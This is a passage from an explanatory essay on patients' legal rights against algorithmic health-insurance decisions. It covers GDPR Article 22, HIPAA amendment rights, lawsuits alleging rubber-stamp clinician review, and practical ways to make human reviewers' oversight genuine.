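The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that this leaves people with too little control over what companies infer about them. They proposed that a company should have to show that its data are relevant and its method reliable before using a risky inference. People should then be able to challenge the inference. Such a right would suit Ruth's objection to the mood app's prediction, but the GDPR contains no general right of this kind.

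HIPAA gives American patients a weaker version of the right to correct, letting them ask a clinic or insurer to amend their records. The institution can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which has to accompany later disclosures of the disputed information. Ruth's next doctor would then receive her explanation of her ankle along with the record. She usually couldn't use this process for records held by the company that made her watch, because HIPAA does not generally cover watchmakers.

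### When a clinician signs what the software recommends

European regulators say in their guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The easiest way for an insurer to try this would be to put a doctor's name on the decision, but the guidance requires the person involved to have the authority and competence to change it. A Dutch appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber in 2023, when it found that human involvement in deactivating several drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

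Lawsuits describe what a nominal review might look like in health insurance. According to Potter, patients suing the insurer Cigna allege that its PxDx system let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, no doctor could have read the files. KFF describes a similar case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without judging whether each patient needed the care. The company settled by paying into a fund for the people affected.

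The harder cases are reviews that are genuine but cursory. Suppose a doctor spends three minutes on Ruth's file, reads the software's summary and agrees with it. The doctor has the power to disagree, and sometimes does. A court might well find that the doctor made the decision, and Ruth would then lose her right under Article 22 to contest it. The law therefore gives people a right to human review when software decided alone, but does little for them if someone reviewed their case in a hurry. American laws that forbid AI from being the "sole" basis for a refusal have the same weakness.

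Ruth would have to use other routes, such as her insurer's appeals process, an ombudsman or a claim that the insurer broke its contract. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a French system that flags welfare recipients for investigation. They distinguished court cases from these other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. The experts also stressed that neither explanations nor a right to contest will achieve much if the policy behind a system is flawed. If Ruth objects to the 20-session limit itself, a patients' organisation could press that objection better than she could.

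### Giving a reviewer the chance to disagree

The way an institution organises reviewers' work is more useful evidence about a review than a reviewer's signature or a high rate of agreement with the software. A signature proves little, and reviewers may agree with the software often because it is usually right.

The time available for each review is the easiest thing to check. If an insurer's software flags 10,000 patients a month and five clinicians each spend 150 hours a month reviewing them, each patient gets four and a half minutes. That is not enough time to read the notes from 24 therapy sessions. The insurer would have to hire more reviewers or flag fewer people.

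Incentives matter as much, because a clinician who faces discipline for departing from the software's estimate isn't free to disagree with it, even with the formal authority to do so. The reported 1% target at naviHealth would therefore be important evidence if the plaintiffs can prove it, and the court ordered United to disclose how it evaluated its staff for the same reason. A sensible insurer would protect reviewers who depart from a recommendation and give reasons, and would examine the work of reviewers who never depart from one.

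Reviewers also need enough information and expertise to disagree with the software. Ruth's reviewer should have the therapist's notes and Ruth's letter as well as the session count, and should understand how panic attacks are treated. It would help if the reviewer wrote down a provisional view before seeing the software's recommendation. Disability Rights Florida suggests that patients ask who reviewed the request, what that person's qualifications are and whether they saw the full record. An insurer with a real review process should be able to answer these questions in one phone call.

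An institution can test its reviewers by mixing old cases into their ordinary work without telling them, with safeguards so that no real patient loses care. For example, it could use 50 cases in which independent clinicians agree that the software was wrong. If reviewers approve 45 of the 50 bad recommendations, they are catching one mistake in ten. The institution should also include cases in which the software was right, to identify any reviewer who rejects everything.

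Someone other than the employee who approved the batch should review Ruth's appeal, and the insurer should keep paying for her therapy until that reviewer decides. Otherwise, even if the review is careful and she wins, her therapist may already have given her weekly appointment to someone else.
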